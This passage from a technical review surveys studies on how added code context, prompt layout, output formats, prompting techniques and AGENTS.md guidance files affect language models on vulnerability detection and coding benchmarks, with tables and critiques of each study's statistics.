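| Model and input | PrimeVul | TitanVul | CleanVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPRVul, complete | 67.8% | 73.8% | 64.9% |
| CPRVul without filtering | 65.4% | 72.2% | 62.5% |
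| CPRVul without reasoning training | 52.5% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| UniXcoder, function alone | 56.7% | 63.7% | 58.2% |
| UniXcoder, raw context | 54.2% | 62.9% | 55.2% |
| UniXcoder, filtered context | 55.3% | 62.9% | 54.8% |

Filtering added about two points for the model that had learned to reason, and training to reason added 12 to 21 points. UniXcoder did worse with either kind of context than with the function alone. The comparison did not include a version of Qwen trained to reason about the function alone, so it does not show how much of CPRVul's success depends on callers and callees.

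The position of the context made a small difference. On PrimeVul, accuracy was 67.8% with the context after the function, 65.6% with it before, and 64.6% with it inserted as comments.

*ChainVul* suggests what ideal filtering could achieve. Sun and colleagues traced each vulnerability to its root cause and gave the models only the code involved, typically about 2,200 tokens. Results improved for all four models tested, by up to 13% in F1 and 16% in pairwise accuracy. But this is an oracle experiment, in which the code is selected using prior knowledge of the flaw, and removing all unrelated code also gives the model a hint about where to look.

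### Static analysis in a search for unknown flaws

In the studies so far, the model judged a function someone had already selected. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had agents search about 150 files of a real web service for undisclosed flaws, so the models could not remember them.

The extra context came from CodeQL, a program that analyses code without running it. It listed callers and callees, places where outside data enters, sensitive operations and existing checks. The researchers compared three prompts: a minimal one, a detailed one that listed vulnerability types and gave advice on avoiding false reports, and the detailed one with the CodeQL context added. The table shows the average number of confirmed flaws over two runs. The percentages are false-report rates, the share of reports that later checks rejected or could not confirm.

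| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 (10.0%) | 86.5 (6.5%) | 80.0 (5.3%) |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 (18.4%) | 91.5 (11.2%) | 87.0 (18.3%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 (13.3%) | 71.5 (28.4%) | 42.0 (29.4%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 (32.3%) | 21.0 (20.8%) | 25.5 (32.9%) |

Galea Curmi and Wilde's main result is the difference between the first column and the last. The number of flaws found rose by 96% for Gemma, 38% for GLM and 20% for Composer, but did not rise for GPT-5.5. The false-report rate roughly halved for GPT-5.5, more than doubled for GLM, and hardly changed for the other two.

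But this comparison changes both the prompt and the context, as they acknowledge. Compared with the detailed prompt alone, adding the context helped only Gemma, and the other three models found fewer flaws. The changes in GPT-5.5's and GLM's false-report rates also came mostly from the prompt. By a rough calculation from the table, the context led Gemma to find 4.5 more real flaws per run but also to make about seven more false reports.

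Even these differences are uncertain. With the context, GLM found 29 flaws in one run and 55 in the other. The runs with the detailed prompt alone came from another part of the study. They cost about three times as much as the runs with context for GLM and four times as much for Composer, so those two models may have found more flaws without the context partly because they did more work. The costs were similar for GPT-5.5 and Gemma.

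The results also depended on which tool built the call graph. With a graph from a different program, Trailmark, GPT-5.5 found 91.0 flaws instead of 80.0, while Composer found 73.5 instead of 87.0. Only 28% of the facts that either tool supplied came from both.

In a further test on 21 C and C++ files with known flaws, every model found one or two more flaws with the CodeQL context than without it. GPT-5.5, for example, went from 14 to 15, and Gemma from 4 to 5. Gains this small could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the context harms stronger models in general.

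### Why the effect differs between models

Yildiz and colleagues found that adding five callers and callees to the prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's pairwise accuracy from 11.8% to 4.7% but raised GPT-4o's slightly, from 17.6% to 18.8%. Both models' prompts also included worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step.

Galea Curmi and Wilde suggest that weaker models benefit more because a call graph shows them connections they would not find themselves. Their headline percentages fit this idea, but the weaker models also started from much lower numbers. In absolute terms, Composer found 14.5 more flaws, Gemma 12.5 and GLM 11.5, so there is no clear trend among these three. Weaker models can also lose the most, as GPT-4.1 Mini did with callees. Gemma may have done better because it received a list of relevant connections and could open files, while GPT-4.1 Mini received the full code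 of other functions and had to answer at once.

Lira and colleagues propose that the GPT models attend to irrelevant parts of the added code. They did not test this, but it fits the general experiments on distraction and the consistent gains from *ChainVul*'s carefully selected code. But irrelevant code cannot be the whole explanation, because filtering did not restore UniXcoder's performance and made only a small difference to CPRVul. Neither Lira and colleagues nor Galea Curmi and Wilde included a control with neutral text of the same length.

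A model's ability to reason about the context seems to matter more. Adding five callers and callees did not improve GPT-4o's pairwise accuracy with the basic prompt, but raised it by 3.7 points when the model reasoned step by step. Without its reasoning training, CPRVul performed close to chance even with filtered context.

Extra context can also change how often a model reports a flaw without changing how well it recognises one. CodeBERT, another small model in *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, flagged 63% of PrimeVul's vulnerable functions when trained on the functions alone, 73% with raw context and 27% with filtered context. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 53.2%, 52.5% and 52.1%. Raw context improved its F1 score but not its accuracy. GPT-4.1 Mini's 25-point loss could be a similar shift towards answering "safe", but there is no way to tell without the fixed versions of the functions.

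## Prompt wording and prompt format

A prompt can change in three ways while the code in it stays the same. The *input format* is the prompt's layout, such as Markdown headings or JSON, which stores text in named fields. The *output format* is the form the answer must take. The *prompting technique* is the method the model is instructed to use, such as reasoning step by step or imitating worked examples. For example, a prompt for finding the bug in `greeting` could put the code under a Markdown heading, require the answer as a JSON object with a line number, and include an instruction to check every call in turn.

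Studies often change two of these at once. Some techniques also add new information to the context, so a gain may come from that information rather than the wording.

### Input format

Changing only the layout of a prompt once had large effects. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI models on the same prompts in four layouts. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval's 164 Python problems that each of three models solved on the first attempt. YAML is a format that marks structure mainly by indentation.

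| Input format | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4-32k | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 40.24 | 76.22 | 82.93 |
| Markdown | 54.27 | 75.61 | 86.59 |
| YAML | 42.68 | 68.29 | 85.37 |
| JSON | 59.76 | 21.95 | 86.59 |

On HumanEval, GPT-4-32k lost more than 50 points when the prompt changed from Markdown to JSON, while the newer GPT-4 Turbo scored the same with both. He and colleagues read GPT-4-32k's answers and found that it usually wrote its reasoning in plain text and then stopped without writing any code. HumanEval runs the code, so such an answer fails regardless of its reasoning. On multiple-choice exam questions, which need no code, the same model lost only 3.5 points.

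GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain of almost 20 points from JSON over plain text has no such explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo also did best with JSON on the exam questions, while GPT-4 Turbo did worst with it, so a format that suits one model may not suit its successor. He et al. tested the best format against the worst after seeing the scores, which makes differences look more significant than they are. Even so, the difference between GPT-4 Turbo's best and worst formats on HumanEval narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

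Smaller changes to a prompt can also affect accuracy, at least outside code. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites an earlier study in which changes to spacing, separators and capitalisation shifted some models' accuracy by up to 76 points.

Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, tested GPT-4o on five versions of the HumanEval problems. Three versions put the original text into JSON, Markdown or YAML without changing its wording. For another, a small model, Mistral 7B, rewrote the descriptions to make them clearer. GPT-4o attempted every problem ten times in each version, for a total of 8,200 attempts.

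| Version | Average pass rate | Problems always solved | Problems never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 90.1% | 79.9% | 4.9% |
| Markdown | 89.0% | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| Original | 88.6% | 75.0% | 3.7% |
| YAML | 87.3% | 73.2% | 5.5% |
| Rewritten | 74.8% | 63.4% | 18.3% |

The effect size they report, $\varepsilon^2$, is roughly the share of the variation in ranked pass rates that the version explains. It follows from the test statistic $H = 19.18$, the $k = 5$ versions and the $n = 820$ pass rates (164 problems in five versions):

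$$\varepsilon^2=\frac{H-k+1}{n-k}=\frac{15.18}{815}\approx 0.019$$

Differences between the versions explain about 2% of the variation, and most of that comes from the rewritten problems, the only version that did significantly worse. The three new layouts stayed within 1.5 points of the original. The test treated the versions as unrelated groups, although they contain the same problems. A problem-by-problem comparison would have been more sensitive. The test could therefore have missed a real difference of a point or two, but not a large drop like GPT-4-32k's.

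Thureck and colleagues suggest that Mistral's wording did not suit GPT-4o. A simpler explanation is that the rewriting damaged some of the problems. GPT-4o failed 18% of the rewritten problems in all ten attempts, and the team had checked only a sample of the rewritten descriptions. If a description leaves out a requirement, the resulting failures come from the missing information rather than the wording.

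### Output format

An output format can interfere with reasoning if it puts the answer first, because a model writes one token at a time and reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo join the last letters of several words. In JSON mode, a setting that forces valid JSON, the model put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply.

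The researchers also measured how often a program failed to read the answers, which distinguishes formatting errors from reasoning errors. The table shows percentage accuracy on school arithmetic problems. The third column shows results for prompts that specified the required JSON fields.

| Model | Free text | Any JSON | JSON with set fields | Unreadable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.0 |
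| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 | 22.8 |

Claude 3 Haiku's score collapsed largely because it produced invalid JSON. GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON could almost always be parsed, so the 27 points it lost came from wrong answers. When the models first answered in ordinary language and then converted the answer to the required format, most did about as well as with free text. JSON mode even helped on some classification tasks, probably because it restricted the models to the permitted answers.

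Newer evidence is also mixed. *The Format Tax* (2026) counts correct answers even when their format is invalid, so the accuracy losses it reports cannot come from unreadable output. Requiring a format lowered accuracy on logic puzzles by 13.6 points in the worst case, but many other results changed by a point or less. Neither study used code.

In code tasks, a correct solution can fail because it is in the wrong format. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, had GPT-4o translate functions from Python to Java. With a plain request, it scored 0 because it wrapped each function in a class and the tests required the function alone. With one example in the prompt, it scored 77.6%. The example showed the model the required format but gave it almost no information about the code to be translated.

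Bug fixes carry the same risk when the model has to quote the lines it is replacing, as in Sam-Bodden's repair test. Suppose a model produces a correct repair for `greeting` but quotes the original last line as `return "Hello " + user.name`, omitting the comma after `Hello`. The program can't apply the edit because no line in the file matches, so the issue counts as unresolved. Reporting how many answers were usable, as Adkins and Trapaidze did, separates such failures from wrong fixes.

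### Fourteen techniques on ten tasks

*Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?* (Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 prompting techniques with a plain instruction on ten software tasks, using four models: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini. For each task, the table shows the average scores of the plain prompt and the best technique. The measures differ between tasks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

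| Task | Plain prompt | Best technique | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting defects | 66.2 | Thread of thought | 73.7 |
| Detecting duplicated code | 66.0 | ES-KNN | 68.6 |
| Predicting exception types | 78.2 | ES-KNN | 82.5 |
| Answering questions | 51.0 | Self-consistency | 55.7 |
| Translating code | 30.2 | ES-KNN | 42.1 |
| Fixing bugs | 36.3 | Self-generated examples | 36.0 |
| Planting artificial bugs | 68.0 | ES-KNN | 69.9 |
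| Writing test assertions | 25.2 | ES-KNN | 65.4 |
| Summarising code | 4.2 | Self-generated examples | 4.2 |
| Writing code | 23.2 | Self-consistency | 24.4 |

ES-KNN performed best on half the tasks and ranked first overall, but it is a form of retrieval. It finds the most similar items in the task's dataset by embedding search and adds them to the prompt as solved examples. It therefore retrieves past solutions instead of the repository's own code.

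In Santana Junior and colleagues' study, retrieving similar examples raised scores most on assertions, by 40 points. Assertions are the lines in a test that compare a result with the expected value. Similar tests tend to contain similar assertions, and the score measures overlap with the original wording, so the model could do well by adapting a retrieved line. Santana Junior and colleagues did not try randomly chosen examples, so we don't know how much of the gain depends on similarity. In Meng and colleagues' work on review comments, a random example already gave most of the benefit.

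The techniques that add no outside information improved scores less. Thread of thought, which has the model examine the code part by part, added 7.4 points on defects. Self-consistency, which generates several answers and picks the most consistent, added 4.7 points on answering questions and 1.3 on writing code. Self-generated examples come closest to a control for ES-KNN because they have the form of examples but add no new facts. They were the best technique for fixing bugs and summarising code, but did not beat the plain prompt on either task.

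Each task had only about 390 items, and picking the best of 14 techniques after seeing the results overstates its advantage, so gains of one or two points may be due to chance. A poor choice of technique could greatly reduce performance. Tree of thought, which explores several lines of reasoning, scored 0.9 on assertions. The rankings changed with o3-mini, which is trained to reason before answering. Giving it a role, such as code reviewer, worked best on three tasks, and ES-KNN worked best on another three.

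### Techniques on newer models

Wang, Sun and colleagues asked whether techniques designed for GPT-3.5 still helped GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model. They tested three systems that run the code and revise it, then removed the test results and the revision. These are the percentages of HumanEval problems solved:

| Technique | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 90.4 | 93.9 |
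| Step-by-step reasoning | 91.5 | 94.1 |
| AgentCoder | 96.3 | 95.1 |
| AgentCoder without feedback | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| Self-collaboration | 90.9 | 95.7 |
| Self-collaboration without feedback | 90.2 | 94.1 |
| LDB | 94.5 | 96.3 |
| LDB without feedback | 91.5 | 94.4 |

Step-by-step reasoning added 1.1 points for GPT-4o, about two problems out of 164. AgentCoder, in which one model instance writes code and another writes tests for it, added almost 6 points. Without feedback from the tests, AgentCoder did worse than the plain prompt, even though it kept its elaborate instructions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the wording mattered little and that the gains came from running the code. The test results add new information to the context, like the reproduction tests that helped so much in issue resolution. But removing the feedback also removed the extra attempts, so the experiment does not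 separate the effect of the test results from that of the extra attempts.

Wording had more influence on code summaries, which a model graded from 1 to 5. Asking GPT-4o to criticise and correct its own summary raised its score on Python from 3.71 to 4.46. The same request lowered o1-mini's score from 4.12 to 3.71.

A 2026 study followed the question across model versions. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested an older and a newer model from each of three families on 218 Python functions, with 19,620 answers in total. They compared a plain prompt with four techniques:

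- Few-shot prompting adds two examples of inputs and the correct outputs.
- Chain of thought asks for step-by-step reasoning.
- Contrastive chain of thought adds both correct and deliberately scrambled explanations.
- An adapted program of thought asks the model to express its reasoning as code.

The gains shrank or became losses from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Qwen2.5 7B still benefited substantially from few-shot and contrastive prompting. The Mistral results were mixed, and the two models compared have 7 billion and 123 billion parameters, so size may matter more there than age. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current models, though it agrees with the o1-mini results.

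Few-shot prompting again changes more than the wording here, because an input with its correct output specifies part of what the function must do. Rudyk and colleagues partly repeated a 2025 study by Khojah and colleagues, in which only few-shot examples and the function's signature had a significant effect on correctness. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or assigning a persona had no significant effect. The signature gives the function's name and arguments, which the tests rely on.

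### Step-by-step reasoning against retrieval

Few experiments test prompting and retrieval on the same problems. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeGlance*, did so with 1,969 output-prediction problems. The problems cover three situations:

- In 800 problems from CRUXEval, all the logic is visible.
- In 1,069 problems, the code calls public libraries, mostly well-known ones such as pandas and NumPy. Part of the logic is hidden, but the model has probably seen the libraries in training.
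- In 50 problems, the code calls unfamiliar functions. These are pandas and NumPy functions under new names, so that `iterrows`, for example, becomes `traversal`. Another 50 problems are identical except that they keep the familiar names.

Without any help, GPT-4o solved 64.2% of the self-contained problems, 73.2% of those from the larger library collection and 56.0% of those with unfamiliar functions. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, solved 21.5%, 37.5% and 6.0%.

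Wang and colleagues then tested several kinds of help on four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. "Step by step" means the prompt asked for reasoning and, except where noted, included two or three worked examples. The retrieved material was either documentation or the source code of the called functions.

| Problems and method | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
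|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-contained logic** | | | | |
| Direct answer | 21.5 | 46.2 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Step by step | 46.1 | 56.2 | 74.8 | 77.9 |
| **Public libraries** | | | | |
| Direct answer | 37.5 | 49.9 | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| Step by step, no examples | 29.8 | 50.0 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Step by step | 37.9 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 68.0 |
| Documentation | 18.0 | 50.5 | 62.4 | 67.7 |
| **Familiar names** | | | | |
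| Direct answer | 15.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 67.0 |
| Step by step | 34.0 | 54.5 | 77.5 | 74.0 |
| Documentation | 19.5 | 54.0 | 57.5 | 73.5 |
| Source code | 19.0 | 49.0 | 55.5 | 61.5 |
| **Unfamiliar names** | | | | |
| Direct answer | 6.0 | 40.5 | 49.5 | 64.0 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 43.5 | 71.0 | 61.0 |
| Documentation | 10.0 | 42.0 | 51.5 | 71.0 |
| Source code | 14.0 | 35.0 | 58.0 | 64.5 |

Step-by-step prompting raised every model's score by 10 to 25 points on problems with self-contained logic, which required no retrieval because the context already contained all the necessary information. Accuracy on these problems fell by more than 30 points as the number of executed lines rose to 20, while the number of branches made little difference. Writing out intermediate values helps with this kind of long calculation.

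Documentation for public libraries changed the three larger models' scores by 1.5 points or less, presumably because the models already knew the functions, but it cut the 3B model's score by more than half. Telling the models to reason step by step did not help on its own and lowered the scores of the smallest and largest models. It helped only when combined with worked examples, so the examples must account for part of the effect.

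Retrieval should help most with unfamiliar functions. It did help the 32B model, where documentation raised the score from 64% to 71% while step-by-step prompting lowered it to 61%. But with the three smaller models, step-by-step prompting improved scores more than documentation did, by 21.5 points compared with 2 for the 14B model. These results are the clearest evidence that context doesn't always matter more than prompting.

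Documentation helped about as much in problems with familiar function names as in those with unfamiliar ones. The 32B model gained 6.5 points with familiar names and 7.0 with unfamiliar ones, and the two gains were also within half a point of each other at every other size. This casts doubt on the idea that documentation helped by explaining unknown functions, since it should then have helped much less with familiar ones. It may have helped in some other way, such as by supplying details that the model had learned imperfectly. Source code helped more with unfamiliar names at three of the four sizes, which fits the expected pattern better.

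Wang and colleagues state that documentation consistently beats source code, because a model can use a short description without tracing another function. In their results for unfamiliar functions, documentation does better with the 7B and 32B models, but source code does better with the 3B and 14B models. With 50 problems, a difference of 7 points is only three or four problems, so neither ranking is reliable.

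They also did not combine step-by-step prompting with retrieved material. The combination could matter, since in the vulnerability tests by Yildiz and colleagues, giving GPT-4o the callers and callees helped only when it reasoned step by step. The baseline in the comparison is a direct answer, but many current models reason before answering without being told to, so their baseline may already include much of the gain from step-by-step prompting.

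### Context and format in one experiment

No published experiment on reasoning about a codebase appears to vary both the retrieved code and the prompt format, so their effects can only be compared across separate studies that used different models and tasks. *Prompt Design at Scale* varies format, number of instructions and context length together, but it uses an invented text rather than a codebase.

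The closest experiment, in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026), had 11 models write SQL database queries. The models either received the whole schema, a description of the database's tables and columns, in a prompt of about 6,000 tokens, or used grep to search files for the relevant parts. The schema was written in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON, a compact format that few models would know from training.

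Format made no statistically significant difference to accuracy overall (p = 0.484). Among the models that searched files, accuracy ranged from 72.3% with JSON and TOON to 75.4% with YAML. Some models varied more. Llama 4 Maverick scored 71% with Markdown and 51% with JSON, while GPT-5.2's scores stayed within 2 points of each other. Each model ran each test only once, so some of this variation may be noise.

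How the schema was supplied mattered more for some models. Searching files raised the accuracy of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by an average of 2.7 points and lowered the accuracy of open models by an average of 7.7. Qwen3-32B lost 21.9 points, while the accuracy of two of the other open models hardly changed. Both set-ups gave access to the same schema, so the comparison measures how well a model searches and gives little evidence about the value of having the right information.

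Format also affected search. TOON files were about 25% smaller than YAML files, but the models used 38% more tokens with them. Each match returned denser text, and some models searched for patterns from formats they knew better. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches in TOON to find what took 3 in YAML. McMillan gave the models no hints on searching each format, and one line explaining TOON's keywords might have prevented much of the waste.

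## Written guidance files for coding agents

A *guidance file* is a written description of a repository that a coding agent reads when it starts work. Its text is the same for every task, because somebody chose it before anyone knew what the task would be. The usual names are AGENTS.md, an open format that many agents support, and CLAUDE.md, the original format of Claude Code. For the greeting program, the file might contain:

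```text
Web app that greets users. Pages are in pages/, database code in store/.
- Test with `uv run pytest tests/pages`. The full suite takes 20 minutes.
- Unknown visitors count as guests. Never show them an error.
- Do not edit anything in generated/.
```

An agent could learn the folder layout from a directory listing, but it could not find the rule about guests by searching the code. It can get that rule from the guidance file only if the file's writer thought of it in advance.

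### Who writes the files and when agents read them

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular, active repositories in October 2026 and found AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or both in 26.3% of them. Projects with both usually make CLAUDE.md a pointer to AGENTS.md, which Claude Code has also read directly since September 2026. A typical project's guidance is 818 words long. On average, about half of the statements are rules, 30% are descriptions, and the rest are references such as commands. Common rules are to check work before declaring it done and to write tests.

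Developers can write the file themselves or have an agent draft it. Claude Code's `/init` command, for example, examines the repository and writes a draft. Zarzycki found that a third of projects' guidance showed signs of a generator, another tool, shared text or an AI-assisted first version, and that developers had edited four in five after creation. Many files therefore mix human and machine writing.

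The agent adds the guidance file to its prompt at the start of a session and keeps it there throughout, according to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026). *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes how some agents also load guidance from a subfolder when they first read a file there, so the context can depend slightly on the task.

### Human-written and machine-written files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., February 2026) tested whether guidance files help agents complete tasks. The researchers used the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, whose repositories have no guidance files, and built a second benchmark, CTXbench, with 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written guidance. Each agent generated the machine-written guidance files with its own recommended command.

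Codex used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Mini, Claude Code used Sonnet 4.5, and Qwen Code used Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each model attempted every task once per setting. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Benchmark and file | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 Mini | Qwen3-30B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, none | 59.9 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
| SWE-bench Lite, machine-written | 58.7 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 32.4 | 48.3 |
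| CTXbench, none | 73.2 | 65.2 | 54.3 | 45.7 | 59.6 |
| CTXbench, machine-written | 65.2 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 47.1 | 57.8 |
| CTXbench, human-written | 70.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 53.6 | 62.0 |

Neither human-written nor machine-written guidance files made a significant difference compared with no file, but human-written files beat machine-written ones by about four points (p = 0.038). Machine-written files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXbench, and human-written files raised it by about 19%.

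The result for human-written files (p = 0.21) is compatible with a true effect of very roughly one point of harm to six points of gain, so a modest benefit remains possible.

Machine-written files may fail to help because they repeat information already in the repository. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation from the CTXbench repositories, the machine-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the human-written ones. A guidance file may therefore be more useful in a project with little documentation.

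A clearer task description made a much larger difference than any guidance file. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the SWE-bench issues as detailed specifications. Without a guidance file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8% and Qwen's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The model that wrote the specifications had seen the human fix, so it may have included details that no user could have supplied. But the result agrees with the oracle experiments, in which knowing exactly what the program should do helped most.

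### More testing and searching, but not more fixes

The agents responded to the files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python projects, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Projects that mention `uv` are also the ones that use it, which explains part of this difference. But agents also ran more tests, searched more and read more files on the same tasks with guidance than without it. GPT-5.2 used about 20% more reasoning tokens on CTXbench with human-written files.

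This extra work raised costs without clearly improving the results. Removing the testing instructions from machine-written files cut GPT-5.2's cost by 21% on CTXbench and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success.

Repository overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Agents took about as many steps to open a file that the human fix changed as they did without an overview, and GPT-5.1 Mini took more. That model sometimes searched for the guidance file and read it repeatedly, although the text was already in its context.

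Other studies found that agents ignore many instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports that agents never respected 37.3% of the explicit instructions it checked, though half of the instructions could be checked against three or fewer commits. Compliance also depends on how an instruction is worded. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested a policy in four writing styles on CTXbench tasks. Depending on the style, Claude Opus 5 complied 64% to 78% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 complied 17% to 72%.

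### Always loaded or fetched on request

An agent could also fetch guidance only when it needs it. Khatri (July 2026) compared three set-ups in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, using real changes from three Python projects. The agent had no guidance, the full AGENTS.md in its prompt, or a folder of topic files with a hint to consult them. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, three times in each set-up, for a total of 288 evaluated runs.

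| Guidance | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Always loaded | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Fetched on request | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of the differences is significant. The comparison between loading and fetching is also imperfect because the topic files in two of the three projects contained about 10 and 18 times as much text as AGENTS.md.

The experiment could detect only very large effects. Most tasks were so easy or so hard that the agent always passed or always failed them, whatever guidance it had, so only a few could show a difference. In Khatri's simulations, even a true effect of 30 points would have reached significance only 57% of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

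Khatri also calculates that the true differences are below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but says the sample is too small to establish this firmly. A benefit of a few points is still possible, and would matter to a team that uses agents every day.

To find out why guidance did not help, Khatri read attempts that failed only one to four tests. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent knew the rule it had to enforce but connected the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill, not knowledge of the repository. In 36 further runs on these two tasks, adding AGENTS.md never turned a failing task into a passing one.

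This explanation fits the incorrectly connected check better than it fits the login token. Refreshing the token in advance may have been a requirement that the task description left unclear, and a general guidance file would probably not have included it. The oracle experiments suggest that a missing requirement can cause a failure that looks like poor design.

### Rewriting a file until it helps

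The files in these experiments were not tested and improved before use. In June 2026, Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, presented a method that does this. It starts with a short file containing a summary of the repository's structure and general advice, then repeats four steps three to five times:

1. A language model invents ten small bug-fixing tasks for the repository.
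2. It attempts each task in a single reply, using the current guidance.
3. It judges each attempt and suggests changes to the guidance.
4. It combines the suggestions, and a program applies up to five of them, keeping the file under 3,000 characters.

Shepard and Albrecht used the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both to write the guidance and to run the coding agent. The agent attempted all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified four times in each set-up. A change counted as usable if the benchmark could apply it and run the tests.

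| Guidance | Issues resolved | Usable changes | Success among usable changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 41.7% | 61.0% |
| Starting file | 28.3% | 50.6% | 56.0% |
| Refined file | 33.0% | 56.2% | 58.6% |

The refined file significantly outperformed each alternative across the four trials combined (p < 0.001). Shepard and Albrecht also report that it significantly beat the starting file in every trial, but this cannot be right. In the second trial, the two files' rates were 30.6% and 30.2%, a difference of two issues, too small to be significant under McNemar's test.

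All of the gain over no guidance came from more usable changes. If the success rate among usable changes had stayed the same, the increase in usable changes would have added 0.610 × 14.5 = 8.8 points. That rate fell slightly, which reduced the gain by 1.3 points to 7.5.

The experiment has useful controls. The invented tasks did not come from the benchmark, and the comparison with the starting file separates the effect of refinement from the effect of having any guidance. But the refined files were also 63% longer, and the experiment did not test other text of the same length. That test would matter because Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, found that random rules and rules chosen by experts each added 13.8 points to an agent's score on a selected part of SWE-bench Verified.

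Shepard and Albrecht suggest that the refined guidance helps the agent find the right file. In 31 issues that the agent resolved consistently only with this guidance, the issue report typically named a public feature, but the fix belonged in a less obvious internal module. They did not test this by removing the structural information from the guidance.

The example guidance for Django tells the agent to use test files such as `django/core/tests/test_checks.py`, but Django keeps its tests in a separate top-level folder, so the model seems to have invented the path. None of the four steps runs code or checks that a file exists. Of the lines added across all repositories, 47% described general procedures, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it, and 30% described the repository's structure. The benefit may therefore have come more from the general procedures than from knowledge of the code.

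The guidance also did not help another model. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B resolved 28.4% of the issues without guidance, 27.0% with guidance it had refined itself and 13.2% with guidance refined by Qwen. With Qwen's files, it often described what it would do instead of running commands. Qwen itself lost the benefit when limited to 50 steps instead of 200. It then resolved 23.4% with the refined file and 29.8% with the starting file, in one run of each.

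These gains are consistent with the earlier null results. Khatri's experiment could easily have missed an improvement of 7.5 points, and Gloaguen and colleagues tested files that nobody had refined in this way. The agents also differed. Shepard and Albrecht limited their agent to 16,000 tokens of context, and without guidance it failed to produce a usable change for more than half of the issues. A stronger agent probably has less to gain from instructions that mainly prevent such failures. Their result shows that refined guidance can help a small model under tight limits, but it does not yet show a benefit for the agents most developers use.

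### Commands, conventions and unwritten rules

A guidance file can save time even if it does not lead to more fixes. In one of Khatri's projects, AGENTS.md included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without guidance, 2.4 times with the file loaded and 1.7 times when it fetched guidance on request. Its average time fell from 45 minutes to 34 with either form of guidance. The warning is a plausible cause, but this pattern comes from only five tasks and is not statistically significant.

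*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar saving on 124 small changes from ten repositories. With an AGENTS.md file, Codex's median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and its median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. The study did not measure whether the changes were correct. Its tasks were limited to 100 changed lines, which may partly explain why it found savings while Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs.

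Many rules in guidance files serve purposes that success rates do not measure. A project may require a certain commit format or forbid edits to generated files, and an agent can break either rule and still pass every test. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting human-written guidance files to necessary instructions that are not in the README, the project's general introduction.

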